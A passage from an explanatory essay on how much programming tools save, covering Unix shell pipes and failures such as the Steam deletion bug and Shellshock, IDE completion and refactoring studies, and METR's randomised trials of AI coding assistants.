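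A shell is also useful for repetitive tasks. If someone has to convert 300 images, and each takes 20 seconds to open and save in a graphical program, the job takes 100 minutes. A shell loop that calls a conversion program might take five minutes to write and test, and the same person can run it again next month.

The shell also lets people combine programs that nobody designed to work together. McIlroy told the historian Michael Mahoney in *Interview with M.D. McIlroy* (1989) that he had wanted this since the early 1960s and had written in 1964 of connecting streams of data like garden hoses. Between 1970 and 1972 he kept proposing ways to do it. Ken Thompson, Unix's main author, then added pipes to Unix in one night, and changed most of the existing programs so that they could take input from another program as well as from a named file. The next morning everyone in the group was showing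 off one-line combinations. One of them used a program called `ov`, which laid one page over another to make two columns, and somebody ran its output through `ov` again to make four.

Before pipes, a user had to save the result of each step in a named file and give that name to the next program. With pipes, any program that reads and writes plain text can follow any other. Twenty such programs make 380 possible ordered pairs, none of which needs a specially written connection. McIlroy told Mahoney that pipes had created the idea of Unix as a box of small tools.

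### How shell commands go wrong

The drawback of this freedom is that a pipe carries text without indicating what it means or whether it is complete. If the disk fills up while `sort`, the third command in McIlroy's pipeline, is sorting a very large file, `sort` stops with an error message, but the later commands receive an empty input and finish normally. By default the shell uses the last command's result for the whole pipeline, so it reports success. A person watching the screen would see the error message, but a script running overnight would carry on with an empty list. Knuth's program, by contrast, printed a warning if it had run out of room and skipped some words.

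Spaces are another common source of errors. When a script uses a variable, a named place for a value, the shell replaces the name with the value and then splits the result at every space, unless the programmer has put quotation marks around the variable. Apple's installer for iTunes 2.0, in 2001, left out the quotation marks in a delete command that began with the location of the user's disk. Benson's *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?* (2001) reproduces the command. For a disk called "Music Old", it would receive two things to delete, and the first would be everything on any other disk called "Music". 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2* explains that a disk name beginning with a space was even more dangerous. Pixel Envy's *From the File of Historical iTunes Update Bugs* reprints the notice in which Apple admitted that users with several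 disks or partitions could lose data.

Quotation marks did not help users of Steam, the game store and launcher that the company Valve runs. In January 2015 a user called keyvin reported that he had moved his Steam folder to another drive and left a link in the old place. Steam failed to start, crashed and then reinstalled itself. By then it had deleted every file he owned, including those on an attached three-terabyte backup drive. Two lines of Steam's start-up script explain how this could happen. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the first from the discussion of keyvin's report, and bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) gives the second:

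    STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
    rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*

The first line takes the folder part of the script's name, moves into that folder and stores its full path in the variable STEAMROOT. The command after the two ampersands runs only if the move succeeds. If the move fails, STEAMROOT is left empty and the script carries on. This happens, for example, if someone starts the script from inside its own folder by typing `bash steam.sh`. The name then has no folder part, so the shell tries to move into `steam.sh`, which is a file.

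The other line was meant to clear Steam's folder before a fresh installation. `rm` deletes files, and the letters after it tell it to include all subfolders and to delete without asking for confirmation. If STEAMROOT is empty, only a slash remains before the asterisk, and a slash alone means the top of the file system. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* noted that the comment above the line reads "# Scary!", so whoever wrote it evidently knew it was risky. In a statement that Kotaku reprinted, Valve said that only a handful of users had reported the problem, all after moving their Steam folder, and that its developers could not reproduce it but were adding checks.

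Shellshock, which became public in September 2014, was a flaw in the shell itself, unlike the earlier cases, where the scripts were at fault. It affected bash, the standard shell on most Linux systems, and had been there since 1989. When one program starts another, it can pass along named values called environment variables, and bash used these to hand small pieces of code, called functions, to new copies of itself. A new copy of bash read any value that looked like a function definition, but it also ran any text after the definition as a command.

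This mattered mainly because untrusted users could set those values. Many web servers copied parts of each visitor's request, such as the browser's name, into environment variables before starting a script. An attacker could send a request whose "browser name" was an empty function followed by a command, and the server would run the command. Attackers began doing so almost at once, and the first fix for bash was incomplete. Ordinary use had not exposed the flaw in 25 years. That record is reassuring for a compiler bug that only a strange program triggers, but much less so for a security flaw, because attackers look for strange inputs. The victims could also include owners of servers that used bash, even if they had never typed a shell command.

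### Limiting the damage

Programmers can catch many of these mistakes before a script runs. ShellCheck, a free program by Vidar Holen, reads a script without running it and points out likely errors, such as variables without quotation marks. Its documentation lists Steam's delete command as an example of bad code, under the label "Catastrophic rm". It recommends writing `${STEAMROOT:?}` instead of `$STEAMROOT`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. A reader of Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024) proposed further checks before any deletion, including that the folder exists and has "steam" in its name. ShellCheck cannot detect that a correct command is about to delete the wrong folder, and it does not protect against a flaw in bash itself, which users had to update.

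Permissions limit what a bad command can reach. Steam's script ran with the user's permissions, so it could not delete operating system files, which ordinary Linux users cannot delete, but it could delete the user's photographs and documents. Debian, which produces a widely used version of Linux, suggests running Steam from a separate user account that has no access to personal files. The same precaution makes sense for the many coding agents of 2025 and 2026 that work by issuing shell commands, since they can use all the tools described here and make all the same mistakes.

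Backups reduce the damage after something has gone wrong. keyvin's backup drive was attached to his computer and writable, so he lost the backups along with the originals. Most of his important files survived because he also had copies online, and he called it "a huge hassle" but not a disaster.

In the net value formula, ShellCheck and permissions mainly lower the chance of a serious loss, and backups reduce the time needed to recover from one. Suppose a script saves ten minutes each time it runs, but a bad run destroys files that take 40 hours to recreate. The break-even point is one bad run in 240. If a backup reduces the repair to two hours, the break-even point is one in 12.

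### Accepted without a trial

Few measurements seem to exist of how much working time the shell saves. Hoyt's figures are for computer running time, and nobody timed Knuth and McIlroy under the same conditions. McIlroy suggested that an ordinary programmer would need weeks to build something like Knuth's program, but he was guessing, and few people would have wanted to build such a program. The evidence for FORTRAN at least includes the Service Bureau Corporation's cost records.

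The evidence for the shell's value is testimony and long use. Spinellis says he uses Unix commands many times a day and very rarely meets a task he cannot solve by joining a couple of them. He also teaches an online course on these tools, so his experience is probably a poor guide to what a beginner would gain. McIlroy mentioned a small poll of eminent programmers in which everyone with Unix experience, and nobody else, proposed sorting as the quick way to count words. Knowing the tools evidently changes how people approach a problem, though the poll did not record whether the Unix users finished sooner.

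Continued use is some evidence of the shell's value. Many programmers still choose it for part of their work even though they have file managers and Python on the same computer, usually at no extra charge, so they presumably find it worthwhile for those jobs. Their choice doesn't show how much they gain, and METR's trial gives reason not to treat their own estimates as a measurement.

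## Integrated development environments

An IDE can log every command its user gives, so there is much better evidence of how people use IDEs than of how they use the shell. Researchers have also run controlled experiments on some parts of IDEs. Much of this work concerns Eclipse, a free IDE whose users mostly write Java. IDEs are far older than Eclipse. An article in ACM Queue dates arguably the first one, for the language BASIC at Dartmouth College, to 1964.

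### How an IDE produces and changes code

Completion finishes a name that the programmer has begun to type. Robbes and Lanza, in *Improving Code Completion with Program History*, give the example of a programmer who types "remove" after a variable that stands for a button on the screen. Eclipse looks up the variable's type, JButton, which has more than 400 methods (functions that belong to a type). It then lists the 22 whose names begin with "remove", in alphabetical order, and the programmer picks one. Programmers can still pick the wrong method, but every name on the list exists and applies to a button. As *Learning from Examples to Improve Code Completion Systems* points out, this keeps them from writing code that will not compile.

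Completion works less well in languages without type declarations. In Smalltalk a variable can hold any kind of object, so the VisualWorks IDE has to search about 27,000 method names, and its menu often has more than 50 entries.

Templates insert whole blocks of routine code. If a programmer types `get` between two methods and asks for completion, Eclipse offers to write a getter (a short method that returns one stored value) for each value that lacks one. The Eclipse Wiki's *FAQ How can Content Assist make me the fastest coder ever?* gives this and several similar examples. Lea would handle this kind of boilerplate with text-replacement commands.

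Refactoring means changing the structure of a program without changing what it does. For example, a programmer can move ten lines into their own method by selecting them and choosing Extract Method. The IDE finds which existing variables the lines read and makes these the new method's inputs. If the lines change a variable that later code uses, the method returns its new value. The IDE then replaces the original lines with a call to the new method. A Java method can return only one value, so if later code needs two, the IDE can't extract the method.

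With immediate error marking, the IDE checks the program while the programmer types and underlines errors such as a misspelt name or a missing bracket within a second or so. A compiler would report the same mistakes, but later.

### Renaming a function used in many files

Suppose a bank's Java program has a method called `close` that closes a customer's account, and the bank wants to rename it `deactivate`. There are 40 calls to the method in 25 files. A programmer could replace the text "close" throughout the program or use the IDE's Rename command, which looks up what each name refers to and changes only references to this method. The table shows how each approach handles some typical lines.

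| Text in the program | Should it change? | Replacing the text everywhere | Rename command |
|---|---|---|---|
| `account.close()` | Yes | Changes it | Changes it |
| `file.close()`, a library method with the same name | No | Changes it, and the program no longer compiles | Leaves it alone |
| `closeDate`, a variable | No | Turns it into `deactivateDate` | Leaves it alone |
| `send("close")`, a message to another company's system | No | Changes it, and the other system rejects the message | Leaves it alone |
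| `getMethod("close")`, which looks up the account method by name while the program runs | Yes | Changes it | Misses it, and the program fails at that line |
| A comment that mentions `close` | Yes | Changes it | Usually leaves the old name |

Replacing the text changes too much, while the Rename command misses some text that should change. The compiler will catch the mistake with `file.close()`, but not the two mistakes in quoted text, which may go unnoticed until a customer closes an account.

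When a developer renames a type, Eclipse can also change matching text in comments and quoted strings, but this option is off by default. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, 2009) found that developers of Eclipse's own refactoring tools turned it on 15 per cent of the time. With the option on, the command uses a text search for comments and strings, so it can make the same mistakes there as any text search.

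A name clash is harder to spot because the program still compiles. If `close` is renamed to `deactivate` for all accounts, but savings accounts are a special kind of account that already has a `deactivate` method, the program may run that method where it used to run `close`. A refactoring command should check for such clashes before it changes anything, which a text search cannot do.

Few careful programmers would replace the text without checking each match. At five seconds each, 100 matches would take a little over eight minutes, while the Rename command might take 15 seconds. For someone who does one such rename a week, the command saves about seven hours a year, which is useful but not enough to change their work much.

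### What programmers use

Gail Murphy, Mik Kersten and Leah Findlater recorded how 41 volunteers used Eclipse in the second half of 2005, for an average of 66 hours each. According to Robbes and Lanza, all 41 used completion. It made up 6.7 per cent of the commands they gave and ranked sixth, near copy, paste, save and delete. In a later two-week count by the Eclipse Foundation, participants called up completion 4,983 times, compared with 8,436 saves and 5,289 deletions.

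These figures show that people like completion, but not how much time it saves. If each use saves two seconds of typing, a hundred uses a day save about three minutes. Not having to look up method names probably saves more, but the logs do not measure that saving.

Refactoring commands were much rarer. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted 3,027 in the same recordings, roughly one per hour of work, and 62 per cent were Rename. In a larger dataset, from more than 13,000 Eclipse users between April 2008 and January 2009, 75 per cent were Rename. Those users ran about 240,000 refactoring commands, an average of about 18 each, though many of them may have sent data for only part of the period.

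Programmers refactor far more often than this, but mostly by hand. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied four developers who maintained Eclipse's refactoring tools, because they had detailed logs of the developers' tool use as well as a history of their code. Two of the researchers compared 40 sets of changes with the previous versions of the code and noted every refactoring they could see. Eclipse had a command for 145 of these refactorings, but for 89 per cent of those 145, the logs contained no matching use of the command.

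Some logs may have been missing, for instance if a developer also worked on a second computer. When the researchers kept only the changes whose logs were more likely to be complete, the figure fell to 73 per cent, which is still surprisingly high for people who built the tools. Four developers are a very small sample, but Black (2012) reports similar results from an extended version of the study, in which four Eclipse developers used the tools for 11 per cent of their refactorings and eight developers of Mylyn, an Eclipse add-on, for 9 per cent. At Microsoft, 86 per cent of 328 developers refactored manually, according to a finding by Kim and colleagues cited in *Industry Experiences with Large-Scale Refactoring* (2022).

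Programmers' own estimates can be much higher. In an earlier survey of 112 enthusiasts for agile development, which encourages frequent refactoring, the median respondent reported using a tool 68 per cent of the time. The survey covered different people, so the gap does not prove that anyone exaggerated.

The developers' choices look sensible for some kinds of refactoring. They extracted a method nine times by hand and once with the command, but usually renamed methods with the tool. Cutting and pasting a few lines is quick, while a rename can affect dozens of files. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suspected that awkward interfaces, such as windows that interrupt work to ask for settings, also discouraged people from using the tools. If so, the tools could offer more than programmers get out of them. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A Large-scale Survey of Software Refactoring* (2022) describes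 how JetBrains, the maker of the IntelliJ IDE, was concerned enough to survey 1,183 of its users about their refactoring habits.

### What the experiments measured

Usage logs cannot show how fast the same people would have worked without the feature. *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Type Systems and Code Completion* (Fischer and Hanenberg, 2015) tested this for completion in a randomised trial. Participants worked in JavaScript or TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, with or without completion in Microsoft's Visual Studio. TypeScript helped a great deal, but the effect of completion was "marginal" and not statistically significant.

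That result is surprising, because all of Murphy's volunteers used completion. It comes from a single trial, and completion may matter more over months of work in a large program than in a short exercise. But the trial is the most direct measurement of completion here, and it does not support the idea of a large gain.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Static and Dynamic Type Systems on API Usage*, Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) varied the language rather than the IDE. Twenty-three students did two short tasks with an unfamiliar library, once in Java and once in Groovy, a related language that they used without declaring types. They used Eclipse for both versions of each task, so completion was always available.

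| | Median time in Java | Median time in Groovy |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Task 2 | 11 minutes | 23 minutes |

All 23 students were faster in Java on the first task, and 21 were faster on the second. In Groovy they switched between files more often and made more searches, apparently to find out what kind of object each method expected. An IDE did not make up for the missing types. However, Eclipse supported Groovy less well than Java, partly because completion relies on types, so some of the difference may come from the IDE.

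Research on types shows that error marking can catch only some bugs. Wilson (2021), in *To Type or Not to Type*, summarises an experiment in which Hanenberg and colleagues found that declared types helped people to understand undocumented code and fix type errors, such as passing a date where a method expects a number. Types did not help with semantic errors, where the code is valid but does the wrong thing. Wilson also describes a study in which Gao, Bird and Barr took bugs that JavaScript projects had already fixed, added type declarations to the faulty code and ran two type checkers on it. Each checker caught 15 per cent of the bugs. These bugs had survived testing and review, so the checkers would probably do better on fresh code. An IDE can show such errors immediately, but a programmer with a plain editor can run the same checker as a separate command.

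The evidence for the value of seeing errors sooner is mostly opinion. Barry Strasnick, chief information officer of the benefits company CitiStreet, said in Computerwoche's *Eclipse gaining ground at five-year mark* that Eclipse made development more efficient because it reported errors as soon as someone typed them. He based this on surveys of the company's developers.

None of these experiments compared experienced programmers in a full IDE with equally experienced ones in a plain editor. *The Learning and Productivity Benefits to Student Programmers from Real-World Development Environments* (Debuse and Lawley, 2012) found no clear consensus in research or practice on which development tools were best. Petersen and colleagues mention a study of Visual Studio in one company, where developers became more productive but more complicated libraries offset part of the gain. This is thin evidence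 for a tool that so many people use every day, and it does not provide a figure for the net value of an IDE as a whole.

### Faults in refactoring commands

A refactoring command can change hundreds of lines at once, so a fault in it could do a lot of damage. Daniel, Dig and colleagues looked for such faults in Eclipse and NetBeans in *Automated Testing of Refactoring Engines* (2007), using much the same approach that Csmith later took to compilers. Their tool, ASTGen, generated thousands of small Java programs and had each IDE refactor them. It then checked whether the refactored programs still compiled and whether the two IDEs produced matching results. For some refactorings, it also checked that reversing the change restored the original program.

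Many of the faults involved Encapsulate Field, which makes a stored value private and replaces every direct use of it with a call to a method that reads or sets it. In one test, Eclipse replaced an assignment with a call to the reading method, turning `super.f = 0` into `getF() = 0`. This is not valid Java, so the compiler rejects it and the programmer can undo the change. NetBeans left a line unchanged where the value was in brackets. The program still compiled, but if somebody later added a safety check to the method that sets the value, this line would bypass it.

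The University of Illinois' *ASTGen* page lists 21 bug reports for Eclipse and 26 for NetBeans, two of them marked as duplicates. Most describe code that no longer compiles, and only a few describe a change in what the program does. In the 2007 tests, the Rename refactoring produced only one fault in NetBeans and none in Eclipse on about 15,000 valid programs.

*Systematic testing of refactoring engines on real software projects* (Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues, 2013) applied Eclipse's refactoring commands at many places in well-known open-source programs, because generated programs are full of odd combinations. It found 77 new bugs in the Java commands and 43 in those for C, but only 1.4 per cent of the Java refactorings and 7.5 per cent of the C refactorings failed. If a failed rename wastes ten minutes, failures at the Java rate lose an average of about eight seconds per rename, against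 the eight minutes saved in the bank example.

The researchers counted a failure only when the command broke down or the program no longer compiled, so a refactoring that silently changed the program's behaviour would have passed. If such an error took four hours to find and repair, the Rename command would still be worth using if the error occurred no more than about once in 30 renames. Programmers could catch some of these errors in the preview that most refactoring tools offer, but they rarely open it, according to the University of Illinois' *How actively do programmers use refactoring tools?* (2013).

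### Programmers who prefer plain editors

Plenty of skilled programmers do without an IDE. SICPers' blog post *Beware the IDEs* describes working in the editor Emacs, with an index of the program's functions and a separate compiler and debugger. The writer happily uses an IDE when one is available but does not miss it otherwise. The writer also asks whether people who build websites with Ruby on Rails in a plain editor are missing "clear productivity gains". They may not be missing much, because Ruby does not declare types, so an IDE has less information for completing or renaming code.

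These programmers show that an IDE is optional, and their choice is rational if an IDE would help them little. If an Emacs user would lose 40 hours to slower work while learning an IDE, and then save ten minutes a week, recovering the lost time would take almost five years. A beginner has no old habits to give up, and someone facing a library with hundreds of unfamiliar methods may save far more than ten minutes a week. Plain editors and IDEs also differ less than they used to, because many plain editors can now get completion and error marking from a separate program called a language server.

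Doing some of the work by hand can be worthwhile even when an IDE is available. ACCU's *Are Refactoring Tools Less Effective Overall?* describes the old method of renaming something by changing its definition and then visiting each call that no longer compiled. Programmers had to look at how the rest of the code used it, and they often noticed other names that no longer fitted. In the bank example, someone might notice that a list called `closedAccounts` now needs a new name too, or that half the calls should not be there. With an automatic rename, the programmer sees none of this. According to the post, such tidying can go on until one has edited nearly every file. Still, some of the eight minutes spent looking at call sites is useful and belongs in ΔV in the net value formula.

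### From listing names to writing lines

For a long time, the main complaint about completion was that the right name could be buried in a long alphabetical list. More than a hundred of JButton's methods, for example, begin with "get". In 2012 EclipseSource recommended Code Recommenders, an Eclipse add-on that shortened such lists using patterns found in large amounts of existing code. The add-on used these patterns to pick out the likely names, but it still chose only from methods that the type had.

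*ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes a Google system that took this further by combining the usual rule-based completion with a language model of about half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. In one mode, the model only reordered the rule-based list, moving as many as three likely names to the top. This improved the ranking of 28 per cent of accepted completions and worsened that of 0.4 per cent. A poor ranking could slow the programmer briefly but could not add an invalid name to the list.

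In another mode the model wrote the rest of the line, or several lines, itself. These suggestions were no longer guaranteed to be correct, because the model could produce a plausible name that did not exist. About 8 per cent of its suggestions in the language Go would not compile. Google ran each suggestion through a quick check that the names existed, the types matched and each call had the right number of inputs. This removed 80 per cent of the suggestions that would not compile, leaving fewer than two in every hundred. In the six weeks after Google introduced the check, the rate at which programmers accepted single-line suggestions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in languages without the check.

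Such a check does not show whether a valid line does what the programmer wants. If the bank's program needs to take money out of an account, `account.deposit(amount)` passes just as `account.withdraw(amount)` does. A rule-based list would offer both names and leave the choice to the programmer. A model that writes the whole line picks one of them, so the programmer has to read the line to see whether it is the right one, which ordinary completion hardly required.

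Google compared more than 10,000 of its developers who had the system with a control group, over three months and eight programming languages. Those with single-line suggestions spent 6 per cent less time between builds or tests of their program. They accepted a quarter of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three quarters of a second, and the accepted suggestions supplied 2.6 per cent of all new code. The sample was far larger than in any of the experiments with students, and the gain is believable partly because it is small. But it covers only one part of a programmer's day, and Tabachnyk and Nikolov do not say how Google chose the control group or whether the quicker work contained more defects. They later withdrew their claim that developers switched between tasks less often, because the result was not statistically significant.

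## METR's two randomised trials of AI coding tools

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant released to the public in June 2022, also suggests whole lines of code, sometimes several at once. Researchers soon tested it in randomised trials, where chance decides who may use the tool. This removes the doubt about Google's comparison, because the researchers can't choose to put the quicker programmers in one group.

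Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Those with Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time, making them a little over twice as fast. *Dear Diary* (2024), which reports a later workplace trial, states that 95 professional programmers took part in Peng's trial in the spring of 2022, and that Copilot made no significant difference to how many finished. *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that the 55.8 per cent figure was the most repeated productivity figure in the research it reviewed on AI-assisted programming, and that every later study of a broader population reported a lower one.

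The experiment shows that an early coding assistant could save a lot of time on one small, self-contained program. The programmers didn't have to work with existing code, and they could see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. Simple web servers are also probably common in the model's training data. Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub and a third for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

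Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials of developers doing their ordinary jobs. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26 per cent more tasks a week. The researchers counted tasks as pull requests, proposed changes to a shared body of code that a colleague usually reads before they become part of the program.

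Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft only 8.5 per cent signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5 per cent only after two more emails months later. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference to allow for people who never used the tool. For example, if an offer raises the share of users by 40 percentage points and average output by 10 per cent, the gain for each user is 25 per cent. This method keeps the comparison fair but makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent.

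Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, also objected that AI might lead people to split the same work into more pull requests, so the count could rise without any gain in productivity. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's customs keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Both points seem reasonable, and the count alone is not enough to decide between them. The choice of measure is a problem throughout this research. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of coding assistants. A typical study used five of them.

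### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and colleagues ran a trial for METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). They wanted a measure that AI could not inflate, so they defined each task before anyone knew whether the developer would be allowed to use AI on it.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had typically worked on theirs for five years. Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split the longer ones into pieces of two hours or less. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer would do the task with AI or without it.

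On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, an IDE with a chat window and a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could not use AI but could still use a search engine. Developers typically recorded their screens, submitted the finished work to the project's normal review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported how long everything had taken. METR paid them $150 an hour.

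The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues then fitted this equation to the times:

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F

T is the time a task took. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the difficulty of the task. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means tasks took 19 per cent longer. The gap in the raw averages was larger, at 34 per cent, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

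The estimated slowdown was 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data) of 2 to 39 per cent. The trial is therefore much better evidence that AI slowed these developers down than of how much. For a job that takes two hours without AI, a 19 per cent slowdown adds about 23 minutes. At 100 an hour, as in the earlier examples, that extra time costs 38, excluding the price of the tool.

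Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut this to 76 minutes, and after the trial they believed it had cut it to 80. The measured time was 119 minutes. Forecasts by economists and machine learning experts were even further off, averaging 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes and found some evidence for five. They also warned against relying too heavily on any one of them, because the trial was too small to separate their effects.

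One factor was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the changes that Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to modify it, and just over half often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9 per cent of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4 per cent waiting for it. Those shares exclude other wasted time. For example, one developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and solving it by hand.

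The size of the projects made this worse. One developer found that AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. Much of what the developers knew about their projects was also unwritten. A maintainer might know that a strange line has to stay because old data depends on it, but the model has no access to that knowledge. METR's preliminary tests suggested that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to such tasks, but left out documentation or tests that the projects required.

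The fourth cause was the developers' own skill, which made their speed without AI hard to beat. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

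None of this explains why the developers did not stop using AI, since they were free to work by hand on any task. Becker and colleagues' fifth cause is over-optimism. The developers kept using AI when it was not helping because they thought it was. They were in the same position as the programmer in the earlier example, who cannot tell which jobs suit the tool and so uses it on all of them.

### Objections to the first trial

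Sixteen developers on mature projects are a narrow sample, and Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows down most programmers. They thought people starting small new projects, or working on code they did not know, might well gain a lot. The result also applies to old models, since developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, more than a year and a half before the end of 2026.

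Some critics thought the developers had too little practice with the tools. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, although almost all had used language models. METR trained them and found no improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI. That could mean the skill takes a long time to learn, but one person is weak evidence. Becker and colleagues noted that a heavy user may also have become slower at working without AI.

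The developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. But this was true with or without AI, so it would explain the slowdown only if it made them dawdle more when they had AI. Some developers said that taking part had led them to overuse the tools, but their results did not clearly differ from the others'.

One participant later said publicly that they had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial, in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. They had mostly submitted neat, well-defined jobs instead of large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down in early 2025, but found this much harder to believe of the models released over the following months. METR's estimate for this developer alone ranged from 200 per cent slower to 40 per cent faster, which is too wide to show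 whether their impression was right.

Several technical objections are weaker. The slowdown was just as large among developers who used a similar IDE for AI-allowed and AI-forbidden tasks. It was also almost the same when calculated from the length of the screen recordings instead of the reported times. The researchers checked 54 recordings of AI-forbidden tasks and found AI use in only 3.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

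The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and continued to do so after many hours of using it.

Developers can easily misjudge how AI affects their speed because they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never see how long the other way would have taken. If they judge time by effort instead, they may be misled. One participant said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another had not really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. Developers can also overlook the time they spend waiting for a model, which one of them spent on Twitter.

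Reports of higher productivity are therefore weak evidence by themselves, even when nearly everyone agrees. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' answers with logs from their editors. Of the respondents, 82.3 per cent thought AI tools had made them more productive, and only two people thought the opposite. In the logs, AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, against 75 for non-users. The extra typing fits the respondents' impression but could equally come from longer code that does the same thing. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a smaller gain in the value of the work.

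METR's trial shows that a group of skilled, careful programmers can misjudge how AI tools affect their speed by about 39 percentage points, and can be wrong about whether the tools help or slow them down. It doesn't show that other programmers who report speedups are wrong, since they use different models on different work.

### The second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and younger ones. Open-source developers were increasingly using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and participants could use the latest tools. The method was otherwise much the same. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories (METR, 2026).

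This time, tasks took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, the 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, the 47 newcomers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take the returning developers 82 minutes with it, and the new ones 96. The intervals for both effects include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. The change since the first trial is suggestive because ten of the same developers took part again, but the other six did not and the tasks were new.

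Bowley (2026) warned in *METR's developer productivity research* against social media posts that presented this 18 per cent reduction in time as an 18 per cent boost to productivity. The arithmetic is wrong, because someone who needs 18 per cent less time can do about 22 per cent more work in an hour. More importantly, METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) called the data an unreliable signal of what AI tools were now doing for developers.

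### The missing developers and tasks

By late 2025, many developers did not want to work without AI, even on half their tasks, and some declined to take part. One of the original 16 was "torn" between helping to update the research and using AI. If AI helps the developers who declined more than it helps those who took part, the trial underestimates the gain.

Of the developers who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

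Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can have a large effect on the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes and two take 20. AI cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 20 per cent. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 per cent. A fair coin flip doesn't correct this, because the trial includes only the tasks that developers submit.

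METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common, though METR thought that higher expectations of AI were the main reason. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, since the lower rate may have attracted different people.

Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they tended to give up on the longest tasks, working by hand would look faster than it was. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. That difference is part of ΔV in the net value formula, but comparing completion times doesn't measure it.

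Coding agents made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer may spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something unrelated for an hour while it runs, and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. The task took 30 minutes of the developer's time, but someone who notes only when it started and ended will report 90. Several participants found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken. This could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on what they counted.

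METR concluded that the results were probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers, and that AI probably helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The problems seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimate can be, but that minority includes the heaviest users of AI.

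A weakness of this reasoning is that the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most, and the first trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge how much it helps. Their expectations were too high overall, but could still be useful if they were higher for the tasks where AI helped more.

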